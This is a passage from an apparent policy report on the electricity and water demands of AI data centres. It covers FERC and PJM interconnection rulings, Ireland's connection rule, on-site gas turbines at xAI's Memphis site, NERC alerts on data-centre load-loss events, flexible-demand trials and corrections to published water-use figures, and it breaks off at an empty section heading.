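*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of the administration's wishes but put the operators on a "short leash". David LaCerte, a commissioner, said that FERC would write the solutions itself if the operators failed to. He called this a duty rather than a threat, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). FERC left states in control of the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell to retail customers, and where data centres are built, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

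PJM had run short of power plants as well as lines. It pays plants in advance to be available in future years, but its last two auctions for this had failed to secure enough. In August it asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. New loads of 50 megawatts or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027 could still connect, but in a shortage PJM would cut them off before calling on the customers it pays to reduce demand. PJM would compensate the data centres at half the penalty rate that applies to those customers in an emergency, and keep a register of every site of 50 megawatts or more.

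PJM's independent market monitor wanted PJM to go further and hold back new data centres until there were enough power plants to serve them. RTO Insider reports that FERC rejected a complaint asking it to establish PJM's authority to do this and said it was dealing with the issues in other cases.

On 9 October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan too. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) says FERC did so because the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to discriminate against large loads that did not bring new generation. The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves "any retail sale" to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), which summarizes a story in The Hill. A PJM rule about which retail customers to cut off first came too close to regulating the sale itself. Two small pieces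 of the plan survived, according to *Strike Two* (2026) in the gas trade publication Marcellus Drilling News.

PJM's other remedy was a special "backstop" purchase of new power supplies. It planned to take offers from 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. The Energy Department then asked for a way to track whether each data centre enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the right customer is charged, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

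The reason for tracking became clear within a month. PJM had intended to buy 6,800 megawatts, but after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at the bank Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A shortage is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it greatly. Demand in PJM peaks at around 160,000 megawatts, so lowering the forecast by about 4 percent would remove over 90 percent of the shortage.

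The regional operators filed their answers to the June orders on 16 November, about 90 days after the original deadline, the longest pause FERC had offered. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. This makes engineering sense because a new plant next to a data centre can remove the need for a line. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes considerably different plans from five of the operators.

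The parties disagree partly because they bear different risks:

| Party | What it mainly wants | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre developers | Early connection, even with limits on use at first | Being singled out for cuts |
| Utilities | Growth, with developers' money committed in advance | Building lines for customers who never arrive |
| States | Control over retail service and siting | Federal rules that override their own |
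| Household customers | Protection from the cost of upgrades | Higher bills for other people's data centres |

Developers had already objected in 2025, when PJM proposed a compulsory version of its plan to cut off new loads first. Household customers have had the least success so far. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). FERC had listed cost shifting among its five subjects but left the operators to propose an answer.

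The PJM case is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the grid to steer AI. PJM runs the largest grid in the country and had a strong practical reason to put conditions on new data centres, but it lacked the legal authority to do so. States have more of that authority, but developers can choose among the 13 in PJM. The dispute also barely touched on what AI companies do with the electricity, since it was about cost and reliability.

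### Ireland's rule

In Ireland, by contrast, one regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, sets connection policy nationwide. Data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. Many of them are around Dublin, where the network is short of capacity.

In 2021 the commission told the grid companies to assess applications from data centres by their location, ability to provide their own generation and willingness to cut demand. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then indicated that it would connect no more data centres in the Dublin area until about 2028, although projects with existing contracts could go ahead.

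The commission replaced this approach in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full requested demand and takes part in the electricity market. After a transition of about six years, the operator must also meet 80 percent of its annual demand with additional renewable power generated in Ireland. The grid companies still take local shortages into account, so the rule does not guarantee a connection in Dublin.

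Ireland's rule resembles the "bring your own capacity" part of the PJM plan, and the Irish commission could impose it because it had sole jurisdiction. Some developers had planned to run data centres on gas without a grid connection, which would have bypassed the rule, so the government said in a 2022 policy statement that such sites would generally not be in line with national policy.

The rule probably gives Ireland real influence over data centres there, but much less over AI. A company that dislikes the terms can build in another European country and serve Irish users from there, with an added delay of a few hundredths of a second. A single country's limit would bind an AI developer only if it had a reason to build in that country, such as cheap land, low tax or rules that require data to stay there.

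### Generating power on site

A developer facing a long queue can build its own power plant, and such plans have multiplied in the United States. In early 2026 Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 46 planned data centres that would generate their own power, totalling 56 GW, or about 30 percent of all planned US data centre capacity. These are announced plans, with the same weakness as the Texas queue, and only a small part of that capacity was running.

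The best-known working example of using on-site power to avoid waiting for a grid connection is Colossus, a training site that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to go from starting work to running 100,000 chips. The local utility could not supply nearly enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines mounted on trailers. A 150-megawatt substation opened only in the spring of 2025, and much of the site depended on turbines for most of a year.

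Trailer-mounted turbines arrive quickly because they are small and some companies rent them. Large, efficient turbines have the long waits described earlier, so developers have also turned to smaller machines, including aircraft-engine turbines, piston engines and fuel cells, which burn more fuel or cost more per unit of power. If enough developers do this, the small machines will have a backlog too.

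On-site power is often worth its higher cost. If the cost of delay rises steadily, estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues imply that on-site power at twice the grid price pays for itself once it saves about ten months. A large gas plant cost roughly $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt in 2025, so 1 GW would cost around $2 billion to $2.5 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips it would supply.

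Reliability adds to the cost of on-site power. A grid draws on hundreds of power plants, so one breakdown hardly matters, but a campus off the grid has only its own turbines. Suppose it needs 1 GW and has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95 percent of the time. All ten would be working only about 60 percent of the time. With 13 turbines, the campus would have full power 99.7 percent of the time, and with 14, about 99.96 percent. Even 14 turbines, 40 percent more than the campus normally uses, would fall short of the 99.99 percent that Microsoft aims for in Atlanta. A campus used for training can manage with fewer spares, because a training run can slow down when a turbine fails. Many developers plan to connect to the grid eventually and keep the turbines as backup.

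The turbines also have to meet air-pollution rules. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and the Colossus site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had several industrial polluters. xAI ran its first turbines without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published thermal images that it said showed 33 turbines running, about twice the number the city's mayor had given. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts.

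xAI then put turbines for its next site over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency made clear that large turbines need permits even when they are temporary. In February the SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that they intended to sue over the Southaven turbines. In March Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 of them.

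Local objections brought xAI legal trouble and some delay, but its chips kept running. Air permits could still become a chokepoint for on-site generation, because a state agency can refuse one and, unlike a place in a queue, a refusal can target a single developer. The Memphis case suggests that agencies often act after the turbines are running, when a refusal would mean shutting down a working site. On-site generation also replaces the grid connection with a gas pipeline, which has an owner, a capacity limit and sometimes a queue.

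### China

China has no comparable shortage, at least nationally. Its National Energy Administration reported that electricity use grew by 5 percent in 2025 to about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, roughly two and a half times US consumption. The increase was about 500 billion kilowatt-hours, enough to run 57 campuses of 1 GW around the clock for a year. It was almost three times the roughly 176 billion kilowatt-hours that all US data centres used in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

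The gap in new power plants looks even larger. China added over 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times what the United States added. This overstates China's lead somewhat, because most of the new capacity was wind and solar, which produce far less over a year than they would at their peak rating. Electricity use is a better measure of the gap.

China still has local grid constraints. Much of its new wind and solar power is in the west, far from the cities where most users live, and the government has encouraged companies to put data centres in the west. But state-owned companies build power lines to a national plan, often ahead of demand, whereas an American utility usually has to show a regulator that customers need a line before it can charge them for it.

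Electricity is not the main limit on AI, or China would be well ahead. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45 percent of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2024, and China for 25 percent. Chinese developers have plenty of power but too few advanced chips, largely because of American export controls. Power shortages matter most to developers that already have the chips, such as those in the United States, which struggle to get the grid connections to run them.

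### Queues as evidence that AI is being slowed

Some companies have said that power holds them back. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. That is better evidence than any queue total, because Microsoft had already bought the chips. But it is one executive's remark about one period, and Microsoft opened its first Fairwater facility in Wisconsin the following June, two years before the local grid expansion was due to finish.

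A queue can show where developers would like to build and how overloaded the engineers are. The later stages of the queue are more informative than its total size. If ERCOT's operating load rose from 5.7 GW to 10 GW in a year, Texas would be connecting large customers quickly, regardless of what happened to the other 400 GW in the queue. ERCOT's figure would still include cryptocurrency mines as well as AI, and it would not separate training from inference.

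Researchers can't tell from connection queues what would have happened if projects had been connected sooner. A project that waits four years in Virginia may be a second choice for a company that has already built in Ohio, or it may already be running on turbines. A project may also be late because it lacks money, builders or chips, and its queue entry would look the same in each case.

A shrinking queue is just as hard to interpret. When utilities in PJM cut their forecasts in 2026, they may have been removing duplicates, or developers may have lost interest, or some may have given up waiting and gone elsewhere. Only the last would mean that the grid had held projects back, and even then AI as a whole might not have slowed. The project-by-project record that the Energy Department asked for would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if it included the reason for each cancellation.

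## Grid disturbance reports and trials of flexible demand

Once a data centre is connected, the grid's stability also depends on it. Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment. They have long planned for the sudden failure of a large power plant, but they have much less experience of a sudden surplus, because few customers were large enough to cause one. A cluster of data centres is large enough, and its protective equipment can disconnect most of the cluster from the grid within a few seconds, which engineers call a load loss event.

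### Virginia, July 2024

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the first detailed account of such an event. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, as they should. Many faults on overhead lines clear themselves, for example when a branch falls away, so the breakers automatically reconnect the line. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. There were six short circuits in 82 seconds, and during each one the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

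Even a brief voltage dip can crash a computer, so a data centre's backup takes over instantly. Most sites use batteries and return to grid power soon after the voltage recovers. Some use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to reconnect these sites to the grid by hand. Some sites also have controls that count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch the site to its own generators until staff switch it back.

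The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then dropped off the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. The grid's and the data centres' equipment both worked as designed, but nobody had studied how they would behave together.

The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz because power plants do not reduce their output the instant demand falls. For a few seconds they produce more power than customers use, and the surplus speeds up their generators, which raises the frequency of the current. The frequency took about four minutes to settle.

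Voltage rose for a more local reason. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage along their length, and utilities compensate with capacitors, which raise it. When 1,500 MW of demand disconnected, the lines lost less voltage but the capacitors kept raising it as before, and it reached 7 percent above normal. According to Dominion Energy's slides for NERC's February 2026 conference, operators switched off nine banks of capacitors within seven minutes. NERC concluded that neither rise had endangered the grid, but that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

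### The events that followed

By early 2026, Dominion had counted several more events of 500 to 1,700 MW, all in or near northern Virginia. Each followed a line failure that the grid's protection handled correctly. The event on 17 February 2025 was about as large as the first. Similar events in Texas were smaller and mostly involved cryptocurrency mines, whose behaviour NERC (2026) reviewed separately.

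Dominion has fitted meters at the connection points of 51 data centres. The readings showed that some sites stayed on the grid through the same faults, however close they were, and that sites belonging to one company sometimes responded differently. This is encouraging because it suggests the problem lies in equipment and settings that owners can change. Schneider Electric told the conference that a software update to its backup systems would let them return to 90 percent of normal power within 0.3 seconds of the voltage recovering. Its older systems wait a second and then take about ten more to ramp up.

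The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 am a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, and about 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. PJM reports that this raised the voltage enough that a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, also disconnected. The two figures add up to slightly more than the overall loss of about 3,800 MW, probably because some sites were already reconnecting.

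Demand in Dominion's zone fell by 22 percent in about a minute. Across PJM it fell by 3.8 percent, according to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). Wharton reported in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) that frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. "They should not disconnect from the grid", said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee.

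The second wave is more worrying than the size of the loss. The data centres reacted to a grid fault in 2024, but in 2026 some reacted to others dropping off the grid. With enough data centres in one area, that could become a chain reaction. This time, capacitors disconnected automatically and operators acted quickly, which brought the voltage down.

High frequency is a less immediate danger in the eastern United States because the grid there is huge. If frequency rises in proportion to the demand lost, a loss of roughly 20,000 MW would raise it by half a hertz. The Texas grid is much smaller, and ERCOT has estimated that losing about 2,600 MW of demand at once could push the frequency there to 60.4 hertz, its chosen safety limit. An event the size of Virginia's would exceed that.

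These data centres were of every kind, and the published accounts do not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing. The data centres' users probably noticed nothing, because the backup systems worked. A training campus without backup, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, could disconnect from the grid in the same way, but it would also lose the training progress made since its last checkpoint.

### The NERC alert

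In September 2025, before the 2026 event, NERC had sent grid companies a milder alert with five recommendations. That alert followed multiple events in which more than 1,000 MW disappeared unexpectedly, according to Desruisseaux's *Responses Due This Week on NERC Alert Related to Large Load Interconnection*. The replies showed that most companies lacked adequate procedures. In March 2026 a NERC working group called the existing reliability standards "inadequate" for the risks from large loads, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). That month NERC's president, Jim Robb, wrote to FERC that data centres had "responded to, and amplified, grid instability", according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* (2026).

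On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. It was only the third in the organisation's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The text, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies:

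1. Collect the data needed to simulate each data centre, including its backup settings and what it is used for.
2. Study how much more computing load each area can take before it becomes unstable, and what happens if many sites drop off together.
3. Repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
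4. Test each site as it connects, if possible with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal.
5. Make changes to the grid, and work with data centres on theirs, so that ordinary faults do not knock them off.
6. Install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with data centres and issue instructions to them to prevent emergencies.

NERC cannot penalise a company for skipping these actions, despite their name. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the companies only had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by 3 August. The alert did not bind data centres, although a footnote says they should comply with operators' instructions.

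On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027 (Meier, *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*, 2026). The drafts that NERC (2026) published in August cover connection studies, operating data and communications, and the recording of disturbances. They apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), up from 20 MW and 60 kilovolts in NERC's first proposal in the spring. The industry approved the drafts in a final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026), and NERC filed its proposals with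 FERC in November.

The first standards leave out the most obvious remedy, a minimum ability to stay connected through a fault, known as ride-through. NERC expects to add this in 2027. PJM wants such rules in place before more data centres connect. In September it drew up its own ride-through requirements, which include how quickly a site must resume drawing power (PJM, 2026). In November it also sent FERC a separate proposal (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

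Texas has moved faster. The rule that ERCOT proposed in November 2025 would make large computing sites return to 90 percent of their earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It would also ban controls that disconnect a site after counting a certain number of voltage dips, which were the main cause of the 2024 loss in Virginia. The proposal exempted sites already operating or well advanced, so existing sites would keep their old settings. Cooper (2026) reports in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the new Texas standard are about to open. Cooper, who runs ON.energy, a seller of equipment for meeting such rules, argues that firm rules have not slowed construction.

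### Power swings in training

Training can disturb the grid even when nothing has failed. In data-parallel training, all the chips may wait together at each gradient exchange, and they draw much less power while waiting. Meta reported in its 2024 Llama 3 paper that when tens of thousands of chips waited at once, the data centre's demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts.

A larger campus would have larger swings in demand. If a training run at the 1 GW campus exchanged gradients every five seconds, and the campus's demand fell by half during each exchange, demand on the grid would drop and recover by 500 MW twelve times a minute.

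The timing of changes in load matters as well as their size. Long power lines connect generators in distant regions. After a disturbance, the generators in one region speed up as those in another slow down, and then the reverse, with each cycle typically taking a few seconds. These oscillations normally die away, but a load that rises and falls at almost the same pace adds a little energy on each cycle, like a parent pushing a child on a swing. A modest load can then cause large oscillations far away. In January 2019, a faulty sensor at a Florida power plant made the plant's output swing by about 200 MW for 18 minutes, and power flows oscillated as far away as New England. Faster swings in load can also strain the shafts of nearby turbines.

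The evidence that training runs disturb the grid is weaker than the evidence on load loss. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives "significant oscillations" as one of the reasons for the alert but does not attribute them to training runs. Still, the physics is well understood, and the companies that train models take the problem seriously. In 2025 researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA described three remedies: giving waiting chips dummy work, designing chips that limit how fast their power draw changes, and putting batteries near the racks.

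Dummy work is probably the simplest of these, but it wastes electricity. If the chips spend 5 percent of their time waiting at half power, filling the gaps would use an extra 25 MW on average at the 1 GW campus, or 2.5 percent of its supply. A company that has already paid for the chips can tolerate that cost.

### Trials of flexible demand

A data centre that can reduce its demand smoothly when asked is useful to the grid. Many could already do this by starting their diesel generators, without slowing their computing. News From The States reports that environmental groups cited this use of diesel as an objection to PJM's plan to cut off new data centres first. Recent trials have tested whether data centres can reduce demand by slowing the computing instead.

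The best-known trial took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Emerald AI, a software company, worked with Oracle, NVIDIA, the local utility Salt River Project and the research institute EPRI on a cluster of 256 chips in a commercial data centre. The team labelled each job by how much its user would let it slow down, from not at all to as much as half speed for a few hours. When the utility needed demand to fall, the software slowed or paused the flexible jobs. The cluster cut its power use by 25 percent over about 15 minutes, stayed at that level for three hours and returned to normal without a spike. The jobs stayed within their agreed limits, and the team added no batteries or other hardware.

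A second trial, in London in December 2025, tested faster and more frequent requests. Emerald AI, NVIDIA, EPRI, the cloud company Nebius and the grid company National Grid ran a cluster of 96 newer chips through more than 200 simulated grid events over five days. According to results the partners released in 2026, the cluster cut its power use by up to 40 percent while its most important jobs kept running.

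Both clusters were tiny. A cluster of 256 chips uses well under a megawatt, less than a thousandth of what a 1 GW campus draws. The companies running the trials also sell the software and the chips, and they chose the mix of jobs. A mix makes it easier to cut power because some jobs can almost always wait. A campus devoted to one training run would have to slow all its chips together, which would slow the whole run. The run would usually slow by a smaller percentage than the power cut, because chips are least efficient at top speed.

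Google reduced its machine-learning work during three grid events for a Nebraska utility in 2024, and in 2025 it signed agreements to do the same for the Tennessee Valley Authority and Indiana Michigan Power. These contracts are better evidence than a trial would be that a large company can tolerate occasional cuts in its power use, though Google can also move work between many sites.

### How much flexible load the grid could take

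In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the US grid could serve without new power plants if the new users sometimes cut back. Grids are built for their busiest hours, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. The researchers used nine years of hourly data from 22 grid areas that together have 95 percent of national peak demand. They assumed that each area could always supply its past peak for the season, added a constant new load, and calculated how much of that load would go unserved.

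| Share of a year's energy the new users give up | New load the grid could host | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25 percent of a year's energy is the same as shutting down completely for about 22 hours. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of about 26 percent, almost exactly what the Phoenix cluster achieved, and the average cut would also last less time than the Phoenix test. But in about one in eight of those hours, or roughly ten a year, the new users would have to give up more than half their demand. Slowing jobs as in Phoenix would not be enough then, and the users would need batteries, generators or another site to take the work.

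The estimate is almost certainly too generous for any particular place. It leaves out bottlenecks on transmission lines, and it assumes that the power plants that met past peaks will be available whenever the new load needs them, though many are shut for maintenance in spring and autumn. It also assumes that the new load is spread across the country wherever there is room, whereas data centres cluster in places like northern Virginia.

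Even so, the terms look very good for developers. At $550,000 an hour, 22 hours of idle chips would cost Microsoft's Atlanta campus about $12 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a campus of that size over $3 billion. Developers that resist flexible connections are presumably worried mainly that a grid operator will ask for far more than 22 hours.

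### From request to order

Software that lets a data centre cut its power use on request can also carry out compulsory cuts, because it needs only a target and a deadline, whether the target comes from a contract, a grid operator or a government. The seventh action in the NERC alert would create a channel for such instructions, and Texas law already allows compulsory cuts at newer sites in an emergency.

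In the trials, the data centre's own systems decided which jobs to slow, so an order to reduce demand works only if the company carries it out. A utility can enforce an order by opening the breakers at the substation, but this cuts power to the whole site. Abruptly disconnecting a running 1 GW campus would cause a load loss two thirds the size of the July 2024 event. A utility would therefore want to reduce the load in stages, which requires the company's cooperation.

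Cuts like those in these trials would hardly slow AI development. A training run that loses a quarter of its speed for three hours finishes 45 minutes late. A government trying to hold back a frontier model would need deep cuts lasting weeks or months, far beyond anything in the trials or the Duke estimate, and a company with several campuses could move the work elsewhere. Grid operators' powers are meant to keep the electricity supply reliable, and courts might not accept their use for another purpose. Security researchers have warned that an intruder who can manipulate large computing loads could deliberately destabilise a grid, so any channel for remote orders would need strong protection.

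The meters may be more useful to governments than the orders. Under the first action in the alert, grid companies would know whether a site trains models or runs them, and fast recorders at the connection could show the regular power swings of a large training run. An inspector could use these records to check whether a company had paused training. The check would be far from conclusive, because the batteries and dummy work that protect the grid from these swings would also hide them from the meter.

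## Water records, cooling failures and local disputes

An AI campus needs cooling as well as chips and a grid connection, and many campuses cool their equipment by evaporating water from the local supply. Published figures for this water use are hard to compare because they include different things. *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 studies, applied the range of methods from the American studies to a single case and got estimates that differed about 24-fold.

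### What the figures count

Water withdrawal is everything a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiles withdrawals for 65 large sites around the world and consumption for 36 of them. The typical site consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew, against about 12 percent for American public water supplies as a whole, where households return most of their water through the sewers. A gallon withdrawn for a data centre therefore depletes the local basin about six times as much as an average gallon from the mains.

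Generating electricity for data centres also consumes water. Most gas, coal and nuclear plants use water for cooling, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose water to evaporation. The usual baseline is a December 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, the laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons (66 billion litres) on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons (800 billion litres). Together that is under 1 percent of national water consumption. The laboratory's June update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), revised only the electricity estimates, so the 2024 water figures remain current.

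In a newer national estimate, *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi and Dominici (2026) put the water consumption of 472 hyperscale sites, the very large ones that technology companies run, at about 300 billion litres a year, with 74 billion on site and 226 billion at power plants. Power plant consumption is three times on-site consumption, compared with twelve times in the Berkeley estimate. Most of this difference comes from the water assumed for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, which works out at about 2 litres in the newer estimate and 4.5 in the older one.

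Such estimates depend heavily on how they count hydropower's water use. Guidi and Dominici count 8 litres of reservoir evaporation for each kilowatt-hour of hydropower. Other analysts object that reservoirs also store drinking water and control floods, so only part of the evaporation should be attributed to electricity. Without this evaporation, the power plant figure falls from 226 billion litres to 128 billion. Guidi and Dominici's on-site figure is also modelled, and assumes the same water use per kilowatt-hour everywhere. Their map of on-site use therefore shows where the data centres are, but gives little information about how any one of them is cooled.

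On-site and power plant water use also affect different places. On-site use draws mainly on drinking water systems and overlaps most severely with water scarcity in the western and south-central United States. Power plants mostly use water that is not fit to drink, and three grid regions account for 59 percent of power plant use. A town council deciding on a data centre mostly needs the on-site figure.

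Data centres can use a large share of a town's water even though their share of national use is tiny. The typical site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data withdrew 121,000 gallons (460,000 litres) a day, nearly seven times as much as a large office building, and the heaviest user withdrew 3.9 million gallons. Daily averages understate the burden on a water utility, which has to size its pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that a data centre's highest daily demand is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. At six times its average, the typical site would need about 730,000 gallons of daily capacity, most of it unused for much of the year.

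### What the companies report

Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion litres) of water in 2025, up 34 percent on the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Amazon published a total for the first time in June, reporting that it withdrew 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) in 2025. Trellis reports a 2 percent fall at the sites Amazon owns and operates. Amazon gave no figure for leased sites, though it leases about as much floor space as it owns, according to Oladimeji's *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025* (2026). Microsoft withdrew 13.3 billion litres in the year to June 2025 and consumed 8.2 billion, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Half of its withdrawals came from areas with high water stress, where demand is large compared with the supply.

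Google's total measures water consumption and Amazon's measures water withdrawal, so the two can't be compared directly. News reports often miss this distinction. Quartz (2026) used both words for Amazon's figure in a single sentence, and the title of Oladimeji's article uses the wrong one.

Microsoft also published water use by location for the first time. Dividing the water by the electricity shows how much sites differ:

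| Location | Electricity (GWh) | Water withdrawn (million litres) | Litres per kWh | Non-potable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 | 981 | 1.03 | None listed |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 | 1,292 | 0.94 | 74% |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 | 420 | 0.29 | 79% |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 | 362 | 0.12 | None listed |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 | 18 | 0.01 | None listed |

Phoenix uses about nine times as much water per kilowatt-hour as Boydton and more than seventy times as much as Dublin. A national average would not predict any of these sites' water use.

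The withdrawal figures come mainly from utility bills and are the best available evidence of how much water a site took. But they are annual totals, so they do not show use on the peak day, which matters most to a water utility. They are also incomplete, as the locations Microsoft lists add up to about 4.7 billion litres, little more than a third of the company's total. Leased data centres, offices and buildings still being tested presumably account for most of the rest. The company's accountants did not review the location figures.

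Metered data are also a poor guide to future water use. According to The Star (2026), Microsoft forecast in 2025 that its sites near Jakarta would use 1.9 billion litres in 2030, then cut the forecast to 664 million. The sites used 84 million in the year to June 2025. The company had forecast 3.3 billion litres for Phoenix by 2030, more than three times the latest figure. Its company-wide forecast of 18 billion litres in 2030 excludes more than $50 billion of data centre deals it signed in 2025.

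Companies often count projects that return water to nature against their water use. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) lists 7.7 billion gallons replenished in 2025, about 78 percent of the company's freshwater consumption. Restoring a wetland may be worth doing, but it doesn't reduce the load on a town's treatment plant that is at its limit on a hot afternoon.

### An error of a factor of 1,000

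Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* describes a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile. The first edition said the site could use more than a thousand times as much water as Cerrillos' roughly 88,000 residents combined.

Hao (2025) later traced the error to a mislabelled unit. Google's environmental filing gave the site's water use as 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. A Chilean government document gave the residents' use in 2019 as about 5.1 million litres, but the figure was in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. The residents had used about 5.1 billion litres, so the true ratio of the site's use to theirs was 1.045.

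Dividing the total by the population would have revealed the error. If 88,000 people had used 5.1 million litres in a year, each would have used about 0.16 litres a day for all purposes, less than a glass of water. The correct total gives 159 litres a day, which is ordinary for a city.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed the problem while checking the book's claims. Hao credited him and sent the publisher a new line, that the site "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". By then the bestselling book had been in print with the original claim for months. Each person who repeated the claim had relied on a respectable source, which had relied on an official one. Undark (2025) republished a WIRED story about the episode.

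The corrected figure is still a maximum, because 169 litres a second is the most that Google's permit would have let it draw. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) estimates that the site would have used 0.22 times as much water as the city, or about 3 percent of the municipal water system. If Hao and Masley used roughly the same total for the city, Masley's figure implies that the site would average about a fifth of its maximum. That fits the peaks that Han and colleagues describe, so it is probably closer to what the site would have used. Hao chose not to discount the maximum because there is no agreed discount and operators can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, for 48 percent more water at three existing sites. A planner might reasonably use Hao's ratio to size the pipes and Masley's to estimate the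 effect on the aquifer.

Hao also corrected her description of a global projection from researchers at the University of California, Riverside. They estimated that AI could withdraw 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, but the first edition said "consume" instead of "withdraw".

Smaller errors of the same kind are easy to find. Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* gives Microsoft's withdrawals as "13 million cubic liters" instead of 13 million cubic metres. Tech Newsday's *Google reveals how much water its datacenter at Oregon gulps* (2022) converts 274.5 million gallons to 1.2 billion litres, which is correct only for British gallons. In US gallons, the volume is 1.04 billion litres.

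### Four local disputes

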